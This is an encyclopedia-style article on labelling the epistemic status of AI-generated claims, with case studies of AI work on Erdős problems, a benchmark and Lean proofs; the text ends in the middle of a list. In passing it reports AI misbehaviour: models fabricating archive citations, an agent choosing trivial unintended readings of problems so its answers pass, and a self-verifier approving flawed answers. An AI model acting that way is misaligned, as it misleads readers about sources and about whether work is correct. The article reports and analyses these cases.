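# Epistemic status and labelling of novel claims generated by AI systems

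## What discovered, inferred, invented and fabricated mean

A claim's epistemic status covers whether it is true, what supports it, and who has tested it. Scientists and philosophers have asked these questions about one another's claims for centuries. Ordinary readers now face them too, because AI systems write proofs, references and encyclopedia articles, propose mechanisms of disease, and predict what proteins do. Much of this output consists of statements that no person had made before.

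A language model, the kind of AI system that generates text, answers questions beyond its knowledge in the same fluent tone as questions within it. As Cochinescu (2026) points out in *Truth for Believable AI*, a reader then can't tell from the wording whether an answer is knowledge or a guess, or whether the system looked up a fact or worked it out.

Some bloggers and forum writers partly address a similar problem by opening a post with a line headed "epistemic status", which tells readers how sure the author is, how much work went into the piece and what checks the argument has passed. Appleton names Scott Alexander, of the blog Slate Star Codex, as one of the earliest well-known users, with entries such as "total conjecture". *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the EA Forum, warns that readers may still accept a conclusion without taking in the doubt stated at the top of the page.

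An epistemic status line usually covers a whole post. An AI system's answer often needs finer labels, because one paragraph can contain a sentence from a source, a calculation and a pure invention. The categories below therefore apply to single claims.

| Category | Meaning | What it implies about truth |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered | True, adequately supported, and new: nobody knew it before | The claim is true |
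| Retrieved | Found in an existing source | As reliable as the source |
| Rediscovered | Worked out by the system, then found in an earlier publication | As reliable as the working |
| Inferred | Drawn from stated data or premises | Depends on the premises and on the step |
| Invented | Made up and offered as such: a definition, a design, a hypothesis, a fictional case | Not a report, so not false as one |
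| Fabricated | Made up but presented as a report of a source, an observation or a result | Open; if true, true by chance |

These are working definitions. People who build labels for machine output have not agreed on a shared vocabulary, and the schemes of 2026 divide claims differently. Cochinescu tags each claim as parametric (from the model's trained parameters), retrieved, inferred, or told (supplied by the user). Cochinescu calls these tags an operational definition and concedes that the border between parametric and inferred is ambiguous. *PAGR* (2026), a design for systems that answer from a store of documents, has three statuses: base, derived and hypothesis. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) borrows its terms from the Indian philosophical theory of *pramāṇa*, the means of knowing, and so separates perception from inference.

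Cochinescu's tags also have no category for fabricated claims. They record how the system produced a claim, and it produces a made-up archive reference the same way as a correctly recalled one, from its parameters. To tell them apart, someone has to check whether the archive holds the record.

### One date, four routes

Take an imaginary bridge and the claim "the bridge was built in 1742".

Suppose someone finds a date in an uncatalogued archive record, such as a mason's account book. If the entry is correct and no one knew the date before, that person has discovered it. If the date was already in a printed county history, someone who copied it from there has retrieved it, while someone who worked it out from the account book before opening the county history has rediscovered it.

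The date may also come from tax rolls. If the rolls list ferry dues every year up to 1741 and a bridge toll from 1742 onwards, but none mentions the building of a bridge, the researcher infers when it was built.

A novelist who needs a construction date for a bridge may pick 1742. That date is invented, and readers have no grounds for complaint if the real bridge was built in 1760.

Finally, a language model fabricates if it writes the sentence and cites a nonexistent folio of the borough accounts. People dispute whether the word "fabrication" should also require an intent to deceive, and the definition leaves that open.

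The date could be right in all four cases. The cases differ in the reader's warrant, meaning whatever entitles a person to believe the claim. The account book provides it in the first case, and the rolls plus a piece of reasoning provide it in the second. Neither the novel nor the false citation provides any, but the novel isn't presented as evidence, while the false citation looks like the first case until someone tries to check the folio.

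A warranted claim can also be false. The mason may have recorded the year of the contract, although the work took two more years. Anyone who trusted the account book would then have had a decent reason to believe a false date, but nobody would have discovered anything. The same sentence can also move from one category to another. If a guidebook takes 1742 from the novel and prints it as local history with a made-up source, the invented date becomes a fabricated one.

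### What each word says about truth

"Discover", like "know" and "prove", applies only to what is true. Nobody can discover that a bridge dates from 1742 if it dates from 1744. People who learn of such an error say they only thought they had discovered the date. This makes "discovered" an awkward label for new output, because it implies that the claim is true, and confirming that may take years of testing.

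Not everyone uses the word so strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Discovery* lists uses ranging from the "eureka moment" alone to successful science as a whole. In 1840, William Whewell divided discovery into three parts: a happy thought, the binding together of known facts under it, and verification. Most later philosophers dropped verification, so on their usage a system that comes up with a new and promising idea has made a discovery before anyone tests it. The strict definition requires verification, as Whewell's did. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026), a proposal for AI systems that do open-ended research, likewise holds that a novel output is not yet a scientific discovery.

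The discovery of oxygen is hard to reconcile with the strict definition, which requires a discovery to be true. In Thomas Kuhn's account, as retold in the encyclopedia, Scheele and Priestley each isolated the gas, Priestley did not recognise it as a new one, and Lavoisier's theory of 1777 treated oxygen as a "principle of acidity" and not as a chemical element. Kuhn concluded that no single act was the discovery. A sensible way to apply the definition to Lavoisier's theory is to label each claim separately. Some of the claims were true and well supported by 1777, but the one about acidity was not, so any single label for the whole theory would have been wrong about some part of it.

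"Discovered" implies that a claim is true, but "fabricated" does not imply that it is false. A fabricated statistic can match the real one, and it is still fabricated because it was stated without grounds. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "epistemia" for a broader condition in which a text's plausibility replaces any evaluation of it, and argues that the condition persists even when the system is factually accurate. The paper attributes this to generative systems having no internal way to test a claim. That may be true of a model on its own, but it is less applicable to a model that runs code or submits its proofs to an outside program for checking, because the claims are then tested outside the model.

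Definitions and fictional characters are invented, and the question of whether they are true hardly arises. A hypothesis is also invented, but it is true or false like any other statement about the world. Someone who offers it as a hypothesis has not yet claimed that it holds. The danger is that a writer later presents it as a finding without readers noticing the change. *PAGR* forbids this. It allows a statement to lose the status "hypothesis" only on the basis of admitted source evidence or a valid derivation from that evidence, and not on the basis of a numerical score, a similarity measure or a language model's assertion.

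### How far an inference carries

An inferred claim is as good as its premises and the step from them, and philosophers commonly distinguish three types of step.

Deduction guarantees a true conclusion if the premises are true. For example, if a town paid its mason in the year he finished the bridge, and it paid him in 1742, then he finished the bridge in 1742. If either premise is false, the date may be wrong even though the reasoning is valid.

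Induction extends a pattern to a new case. If nineteen other bridges on the same road all date from the 1740s, this one probably does too, though it may be an exception.

Drawing a conclusion from the tax rolls requires inference to the best explanation, also known as abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two former friends, Tim and Harry, who are seen jogging together. The best explanation is that they have made up. In the philosopher Norwood Hanson's version, a person starts from surprising facts, notes that they would be expected if some type of hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is good reason to develop a hypothesis of that type. This makes the hypothesis worth pursuing but does not establish that it is true. Critics replied that even this is too permissive, because several hypotheses will usually explain the same facts. A toll that begins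 in 1742 could be explained by a new bridge, an old bridge for which the town had just begun to charge, or a new clerk who kept fuller books.

An accurate label for an inference therefore has to show the premises and the type of reasoning used. *Tool Receipts* gives the example of an AI agent that reports a blood pressure of 120/80, which is a measurement, and adds that this suggests a low cardiovascular risk, which is an interpretation. A checker that could only answer "verified" or "hallucinated" would have to either treat the interpretation as a fact or reject it, and both would be mistakes.

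### Four questions inside one word

The categories are convenient because each packs several answers together, and they mislead for the same reason. Four separate questions lie underneath.

| Source of "1742" | Is it true? | What supports it? | Is it new? | Who checked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked record | If the record is accurate | The record | If nobody knew the date before | Perhaps only the finder |
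| Tax rolls | If the rolls are sound and no rival explanation is right | The rolls and the inference | If nobody knew the date before | Perhaps only the researcher |
| Novel | Possibly, by luck | Nothing, openly | Possibly | Nobody needed to |
| Citation to a missing record | Possibly, by luck | Nothing, behind an apparent source | Possibly | Nobody who asked for the record |

Calling a claim "discovered" settles the first three questions and leaves the fourth open. Calling it "inferred" settles only part of the second, so both labels can apply to the same claim. The date from the tax rolls, for example, is both inferred and discovered if it is true, well enough supported and new. "Retrieved" means that a claim is old and has a source, which may or may not be good. Yang and colleagues similarly treat novelty, importance and validity as separate judgments. They add that a search may find no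 trace of a claim because the claim is wrong.

### How a claim arose and what justifies it

In *Experience and Prediction*, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach (1938) drew the classic distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification. He illustrated it with the difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how the thinker presents it to the public. He observed that actual thinking is vague, fluctuates and tends to skip steps, and argued that the theory of knowledge should replace the real steps with a "rational reconstruction", an orderly series of operations that would justify the result. Richardson (2006) describes the context of discovery as a psychological process inside one scientist and the context of justification as communal and communicative.

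The usual modern reading is simpler and separates how an idea came about from how well it is supported. Aufrecht, in *Reichenbach Falls—And Rises?*, shows that Reichenbach's own version does not neatly match the simplified ones, so the usual reading borrows his terms more than his full theory. Reichenbach also doubted that anyone could mechanise discovery. Arabatzis (2006), in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, quotes his 1951 remark that no logical rules could yield a "discovery machine" to take over the creative work of genius.

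*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) applies the distinction to machines. Human scientists have had ideas in dreams and by accident, and the results were scientific because they were rigorously justified later. By the same standard, nobody needs to understand how a network that proposes a theorem works internally if the proof holds. The argument is sound for proofs, because a written proof contains its full justification.

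Unlike an argument, a report cannot be justified by reasoning alone. The date a bridge was built, for example, is justified by a chain of sources that leads back to someone who recorded it. The provenance of such a claim, meaning the record of where it came from and by what steps, is a large part of its justification, and if the provenance is false, the claim is left unsupported. This is why fabrication does so much harm to citations, measurements and experimental results. It also clarifies a common complaint about AI systems, that the explanation a model gives may not match the process that produced its answer. A mathematician's published proof does not match the process either. The mismatch does no damage when the explanation is an argument that readers can test, but it leaves the claim without support when the explanation is "the experiment gave this value" and there was no experiment.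 An intermediate case is disputed, namely whether a model's output can itself be evidence about the world or is only a hypothesis that needs evidence.

A model's confidence is a poor substitute for warrant. Cochinescu built a layer over a very small language model that chose whether to assert, hedge or decline based on a claim's provenance and a confidence score. It could assert a retrieved claim without hedging if confidence was high, but never an inferred one. When the score was the average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, it ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly less often than chance would (0.41, where 0.5 is chance). Agreement among repeated answers to the same question did better, at 0.66. The provenance tags did not deliver the benefit Cochinescu had set as a target in advance. The test used only 60 facts, too few to conclude much about larger systems,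 but it shows that a score meant to measure reliability can tend to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

### New to whom

The philosopher Margaret Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea is P-creative (for "psychological") if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is H-creative (for "historical") if, so far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's comparison is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare made it first.

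A rediscovered claim is new to the system but already known to history. A discovered claim has to be new to history as well, though only "so far as we know", as Boden puts it, because an old journal containing the same claim may turn up at any time. Her test doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so a brilliant but false hypothesis can be creative in both senses.

Boden adds that someone who had discussed the subject with the girl, and had mentioned one or more of the key ideas, might fairly withhold the credit. This condition matters more for machines than for children, because a language model has been trained on a vast amount of text that may have included the answer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues on these grounds that rediscovering a known law can show competence but does not establish scientific creativity. A stricter test gives the system only what people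 knew before a cut-off date and requires it to predict later findings, though hints can still leak in. In the strongest test, the problem is still unsolved, and researchers record the system's set-up and the human contributions before the result is known.

Novelty is hard to judge even when the literature is available. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested automatic novelty checks by rewording each of 95 published papers into four new-looking proposals, 380 in all, and including the originals in the pool that the checks could search. A useful check has to flag the reworded papers and still accept new ideas. The paper also argues for judging novelty claim by claim, partly because human experts often disagree about whole proposals. A proposal may combine a standard method and a known result with a single new step, so calling the whole proposal new would be inaccurate.

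### Who has checked it

A claim can be true, well supported and new when a system produces it, even if no one can yet confirm this. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes mathematicians who were still working through a 166-page manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, when hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts appeared at various stages of verification. *The Age of AI Agents* also says that machines produce more than human reviewers can handle. The backlog affects what readers may assume about the manuscripts until they are checked, but not whether the manuscripts are correct.

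"Checked" can refer to very different kinds of checking. For a label, human review means that a named or accountable person has examined the particular claim, not only the method that produced it. Validating a method gives an error rate across many claims but does not identify which claims are wrong. Automatic labels give even less assurance. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) attaches such labels to AI answers, along with a record of the supporting evidence, and states that the labels summarise a computation and do not independently establish that the answer is correct.

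A second opinion is not always an independent check. If one system proposes a hypothesis, picks the experiment and interprets the outcome, its approval adds little. Yang and colleagues point out that independence is a matter of degree, since two reviewers may run on the same underlying model, and a replication may reuse the original protocol along with its flaws. They ask for reports to state what differed between checks, such as the data, model family, instrument or institution, instead of counting reviewers.

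## The Erdős problems: solved, rediscovered or looked up

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. Since late 2025, AI developers and hobbyists have used them as a public test of language models' mathematical ability. A competent reader or a proof checker can verify an answer by going through the written proof line by line, but finding out whether the answer is new is much harder. The best-known mistakes of this period involved correct answers that were already published.

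### What "open" means in Bloom's database

The English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős problems for his own use in early 2023, because he struggled to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. He put the list on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the site held nearly 1,000 problems by August 2025, and that a year later it listed 565 as solved and 652 as open. Erdős sometimes worded problems ambiguously, so Bloom chose the version of each that seemed most sensible.

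On this site, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a paper that solves the problem. The literature is scattered, and a mathematician may answer an Erdős question in passing without knowing that Erdős asked it. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, but some of those solutions were already years old. Anyone who reads "open" as "unsolved" will sometimes mistake an old result for a new one.

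### Ten solutions that GPT-5 looked up

According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the Erdős problems site one evening in October 2025 and asked ChatGPT about problem 339. GPT-5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, found a published solution on the first query. Further searches brought the total to ten problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), which Sawhney co-authored, describes the exercise as a search for existing solutions.

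Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Mathematicians, including Bloom, objected because all ten solutions came from existing papers. Weil deleted the post. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* cited the episode in 2026 as a reason to examine OpenAI's next big claim closely.

The phrase "found a solution" probably made the mistake easier, because it can mean either working out a solution or coming across one in a journal. GPT-5 had come across existing solutions, which let Bloom correct ten entries in his database. In the terms used here, the ten answers were retrieved. They were true, and they had better support than a new proof would have had, since other mathematicians had had years to read the papers. Only the claim of novelty, which had made the announcement exciting, was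 false.

### Problem 333, then problem 728

In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics before leaving college, started giving batches of open problems to a later model, GPT-5.2. They noticed that the model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to word their prompts as if the problems were easier.

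Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which is about sums of sets of integers. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a language model had, on its own, resolved an Erdős problem that no human had resolved before. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto acknowledged the error, his second of this kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly. Readers can't judge from a hedge like "to the best of our knowledge" how thoroughly anyone has searched.

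By 4 January 2026 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to find a solution to problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers are divisible by others. Barreto then used Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, to produce a proof in Lean, a formal language whose checker tests each logical step. This time nobody could find earlier work. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and one of the site's most active commenters, had ChatGPT write up the formalized result and posted the write-up.

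Machines thus produced the proof, its formal version and the write-up, while people chose the problem, worded the prompts and looked for earlier papers. Problem 728 counts as discovered, as far as anyone knows. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as open but minor, and says that it was solved with known methods. The label "solved an open Erdős problem" fits 728, but it would also fit a result that changed a field, so it does not show how significant a result is.

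### Tao's register of AI contributions

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, set up a community wiki that tracks such claims and sorts them by how much humans contributed and what the literature already contained. Coloured marks distinguish full solutions from partial and incorrect ones, and claims not yet evaluated go under "pending assessment".

The wiki is no longer updated, and its latest data are from 30 June 2026. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey with Tao among its senior authors, counted the entries:

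| Category | What an entry means | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | No significant human involvement; nobody has identified comparable literature | 57 |
| AI alongside literature | No significant human involvement; comparable literature came to light afterwards | 24 |
| AI building on literature | No significant human involvement; comparable literature was known beforehand | 37 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant human involvement; the state of the literature varies | 116 |
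| Literature search | AI helped to look for earlier or related work | 77 |
| Formalization | AI helped to put a proof or result into a formal language | 184 |
| Rewriting | AI helped with the exposition | 9 |
| Computation | AI helped with calculations | 3 |

In the top two rows, a system produced an answer mostly by itself and nobody knew of comparable literature at the time. The rows differ in whether somebody found a paper later. Together they hold 86 records (a problem can have more than one), and 25 of those are in the "alongside literature" row, so almost three in ten answers that had looked new turned out to have a published counterpart. The rate is rough, because some entries are partial or wrong and some earlier papers may still be undiscovered, but it gives an idea of how reliable claims of novelty were on these problems in the first half of 2026.

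The counts can't serve as success rates. As Jiang and colleagues explain, the categories overlap, contributors decided what to include, and nobody recorded how many problems people had tried without success. A computer-checked proof may also establish a weaker statement than the one Erdős had in mind. Each label is provisional, because an entry can move to another category when someone finds an old paper, and the total alone doesn't show this.

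### Seven hundred problems and thirteen answers

Announcements leave out failures, so they don't show how often AI systems fail. To find out, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, January 2026) reported the study. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, March 2026), by an overlapping team, gives the procedure and the final results.

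Aletheia has three parts, all built on the Gemini language model. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for errors in it, and a reviser revises it. They repeat these steps until the verifier approves the solution or the attempts run out. The agent writes ordinary mathematical prose, not formal proofs that a computer could check, so the verifier relies on a language model's judgement.

The run took place from 2 to 9 December 2025, and 212 of the 700 answers came back as potentially correct. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then cut the pool down quickly, at some cost in accuracy. Specialists inside the company examined what was left, and asked outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new. Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. The other 200 came out as follows:

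| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the question that Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

All 200 answers had passed the system's own verifier, but more than two thirds were wrong. If DeepMind had published them with the label "verified", the label would have misled readers about whether the mathematics was correct, even though it accurately described the procedure.

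The 50 answers in the middle row failed in a more unusual way. Their reasoning was valid, but they addressed a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues observed that Aletheia tended to choose whichever reading was easiest to answer, even where a human expert would have seen immediately that it was not the intended one. The error can also be in the database, which had misstated problem 75, so a proof could answer the posted version without answering Erdős's question. An accurate label has to include the exact statement that the proof addresses, since "problem 75" may refer to two different questions.

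The team sorted the remaining 13 answers into four classes, shown here as they stood in March 2026:

| Class | What happened | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia produced the first correct solution that anyone knows of | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | The problem had several parts, and Aletheia was the first to settle one of them | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Aletheia worked out a correct solution, and people later found another in the literature | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
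| Literature identification | Aletheia found a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Literature identification is retrieval, and the team claimed no novelty for it or for the rediscoveries. Problem 333 is in this category because Aletheia found the published answer in its December run. Barreto rediscovered the result and posted his proof about two weeks later, in the same month. He could not have known about Aletheia's finding because DeepMind had not yet published it.

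Jiang and colleagues warn against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include both proofs and solutions found by searching the literature, and the 700 comes from the site's labels, which nobody had checked one by one. Only 4 of the results looked new, about 0.6 per cent of the 700, and some of the 700 problems may already have published solutions that nobody has noticed yet.

### From nine new solutions to four

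Early on, the DeepMind team believed nine of the solutions were new. Literature searches had reduced that to five by the time the first paper came out on 29 January 2026. A revision dated 5 February reclassified problem 935 as an independent rediscovery, although the revised abstract still gives five new solutions and eight old ones. The March paper lists four new and nine old.

Even the March paper isn't entirely consistent. Its table of results leaves out Problem 935, but a later passage still rates it alongside the four new solutions. Other publications have since given different counts. Quanta Magazine reported four new and nine old solutions in August 2026, but Jiang and colleagues, who covered material up to October, repeated the earlier abstract's count of five new and eight old. Because a label that depends on a literature search can change even when the mathematics does not, as happened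 here, it needs a date, and anyone who copies the label should include that date.

Feng and colleagues call their classification at best an upper bound on novelty, because they may have missed earlier solutions despite searching hard. Earlier AI-assisted solutions to problems 1026, 397, 333 and 281 were all initially claimed to be novel but turned out to overlap with the literature. For 281, the AI's argument differed from the published one.

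The team thinks that human mathematicians rarely duplicate published work in this way, at least in recent decades. Its explanation is that many of the AI solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid them much attention if a human had written them, so earlier versions could easily go unnoticed. Problem 1089 is an extreme case, having stayed "open" because its solution was obscure rather than because it was difficult. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai answers it, and they seem not to have realised that they were resolving an Erdős problem.

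### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Before calling a result an independent rediscovery, the team checked the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure that it had not taken the solution directly from the earlier paper. This rules out a look-up during the run, but the model may still have learned the proof, or a discussion of it, from its training data. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model reproduces knowledge from its training without attribution.

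Problem 397 shows why the worry is reasonable. Erdős's question dates from 1980 and is nearly identical to a problem from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The test problem has been on a public problem-solving forum since 2012. Such posts are plausible training material, so Aletheia may have worked out the answer, reproduced it from its training data, or done some of both. The published evidence doesn't show which.

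"Plagiarism" is a slightly odd word for it, since a program does not intend to steal credit, but the harm to the earlier mathematician is the same. A claim that came from memory is a retrieved claim without its source, so the reader also loses a way to check it. Nor can a developer show that a model meets Boden's condition that nobody had supplied the key ideas beforehand. For a language model, "rediscovered" therefore means only that someone else published the result first and that nobody has shown that the system copied it.

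### Levels for autonomy and significance

Experts rated none of the four new solutions as worth a research paper on its own. A newspaper reader who learned that an AI had solved open Erdős problems would probably not have guessed this. Feng and colleagues also say that AI companies gain from exaggeration and that mathematicians gain publicity by overstating an AI's part in their own work. The team proposed a standard grid, modelled on car engineers' levels of vehicle autonomy.

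A letter gives the degree of autonomy. H means primarily human work, in which the AI did a literature search, a basic calculation or a routine proof that the human author could have supplied. The result is still H if a conversation with an AI merely gives a mathematician an idea. C means a collaboration in which both sides contributed something essential. A means essentially autonomous work, in which the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention, even if people wrote the paper.

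A number gives the significance:

| Level | Criterion | Results placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise | Problems 652, 654 and 1040 (A) |
| 1, minor novelty | New, but short of the standard for a research paper | Problem 1051 (A) |
| 2, publication grade | Publishable in a sound research journal | Eigenweights (A); generalised problem 1051 (C) |
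| 3, major advance | Published in one of the five top general journals | None in March 2026 |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None in March 2026 |

Problem 1051 concerns whether certain rapidly converging infinite series have irrational sums. Aletheia's solution is rated A1, with the A for solving it without help and the 1 for a result that was new but modest. Eigenweights are constants that arise in arithmetic geometry. Feng and two co-authors had calculated some examples but didn't know how to find them all. Aletheia found a general method, using techniques from another field, algebraic combinatorics, that the humans were unfamiliar with. The team rates this A2. Humans wrote the final paper, on the principle that an author must answer for everything in it, which only humans can do.

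The people who built the system assigned both grades, and level 2 initially meant only that a paper had been submitted to a journal. Level 2 also covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, from minor results to influential ones, and the team asks the public not to read A2 as "as good as a human mathematician".

The grid has another weakness, which shows in the history of problem 935. The passage that still lists the problem grades it A0, the same as three solutions that look new. Level 0 means negligible novelty, and the grid has no separate mark for a result that turns out to have none. It also doesn't record how thoroughly anyone searched for earlier work. Readers can use it to see who did the mathematics and how much it matters, but they still need the four classes to see whether it is new.

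A letter also compresses a sequence of events, so the team suggests adding a "human-AI interaction card". The name comes from model cards, the short documents that describe AI models. The card lists in order what the humans asked or contributed and what each system returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the generalised version of problem 1051 runs like this:

1. The humans put the original problem to Aletheia, which returned a correct solution.
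2. They stated and proved a generalisation, and asked Gemini 3 Deep Think, another Google system, for a "meaningful, interesting" further one.
3. Deep Think proposed it, with heuristics but no rigorous proof.
4. The humans generalised the theorem again under a weaker assumption, proved it rigorously and found examples showing that the results were the best possible.

The resulting paper is graded C2, and the card shows why. Someone who knew only that an AI had solved problem 1051, and that a research paper on 1051 existed, could easily have credited the AI with the whole paper. For anything graded C or A, the team wants authors to publish at least the main prompts and outputs that contain the AI's essential ideas.

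### Results that overtook the scale

In March 2026 Feng and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no autonomous result had come close to the standard of the top five journals. That stopped being true on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians had generally believed it. The model's counterexample used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that no one had successfully applied to the question before.

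Nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the proof's correctness and importance, so the claim had named human reviewers from the day it appeared. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it, and that no earlier AI proof had come close. The *Annals* is one of the five journals that define level 3. Bloom, who had criticised the use of his list as a benchmark, considered the AI solutions to the unit distance problem (number 90 on his site) and to problems 146 and 183 a watershed, because mathematicians had written numerous papers on all three.

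On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families. One manuscript proves that a fixed region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern the distribution of the prime numbers. Earlier methods could rule out zeros only in an ever-thinner strip. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, said that a human who had done it would have earned "an instant Fields Medal". The result is at least level 3, and arguably level 4.

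The letter is harder to assign than the number. The model mostly worked from a single prompt, but the zeta result was one of a few exceptions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published the system's reasoning for only ten problems and computer-checkable proofs for 127. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and released no data on which ones the model failed to solve. By the autumn, AI systems had reached the top of the significance scale, but outsiders often lacked the record that an interaction card would have given them.

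### Problems chosen in advance

In a 2026 lecture, Tao complained that most evidence about AI and research mathematics had not come from controlled conditions. He said that developers announce successes but not failures, often do not disclose what an attempt cost, and may have guided the system by hand or reported answers that were partly in the literature. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, took up these complaints in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) and added that nobody had been comparing different models on the same problems.

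Their benchmark has 68 conjectures, covering 65 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom picked the ones he found most interesting and difficult, and required that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, he estimated that AI had by then solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The choice also makes another case like problem 333 less likely, because most of these conjectures have had decades of attention and a solution to a famous problem rarely goes unnoticed in an offhand remark.

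Each model gets one attempt to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time and no internet access. The checking program accepts a proof only if its statement is identical to the one the organisers supplied, so a model can't pass by proving an easier version. The supplied statement could still misstate the conjecture, so Bloom reviewed the 18 that a machine had translated into Lean for the benchmark. The other 50 came from an existing public library.

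In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, because some problems had several parts or variants. The agent had unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. Whether it resolved a fifth depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The remaining two are still open, because the agent settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other.

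A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures in the benchmark run. It disproved number 74, about colouring certain infinite graphs, for $218, and proved number 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none.

Astra also disproved problem 1, which Erdős had worked on since 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem. The benchmark score excludes this result because it cost $405, which was over the $300 budget. Astra's prices were not public at the time, so the test had metered its spending at another model's lower rates. The extra cost does not make the disproof less valid, but counting it would have spoiled the comparison of what systems can do within a fixed budget. The paper reports it separately, together with less systematic attempts that had larger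 budgets. Across all its attempts, Astra resolved five of the conjectures, using more than $220,000 of computing in total.

There is little doubt that these five solutions are correct, because every accepted proof has passed the checker. Their novelty is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that an open problem may be solved by a small adjustment of known methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, using three distinct arguments, according to a quick examination. Bloom has written informal explanations of the five solutions, which the paper describes as placeholders until experts have understood the proofs and written them up in full.

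Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the benchmark, showed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's October release. The page labels each solution as coming from an official run, one of Epoch's less formal attempts, or someone outside the organisation. These labels matter for later tests because a public proof can enter the training data of the next model, which might then reproduce it from memory and appear to have solved the problem. None of the models tested by that date had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, before the first of the 17 solutions appeared.

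## Proofs accepted by a computer checker

When a program such as Lean accepts a proof, there is very little doubt about the result, but that result is one sentence in a formal language. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software works correctly. Mathematicians later adopted it, and by late 2026 AI companies routinely released their major proofs with Lean code.

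### How Lean checks a proof

A proof for human readers skips obvious steps and relies on centuries of published work. Lean needs every step, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains, and only a small part of earlier mathematics exists in formal language. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The author, a person or an AI system, defines every term in the theorem. Many definitions already exist in Mathlib, a shared library.
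2. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement that uses those definitions.
3. The author writes a proof, usually with tactics, which are commands such as "use induction here". Each tactic is a small program that tries to fill in the detailed logical steps.
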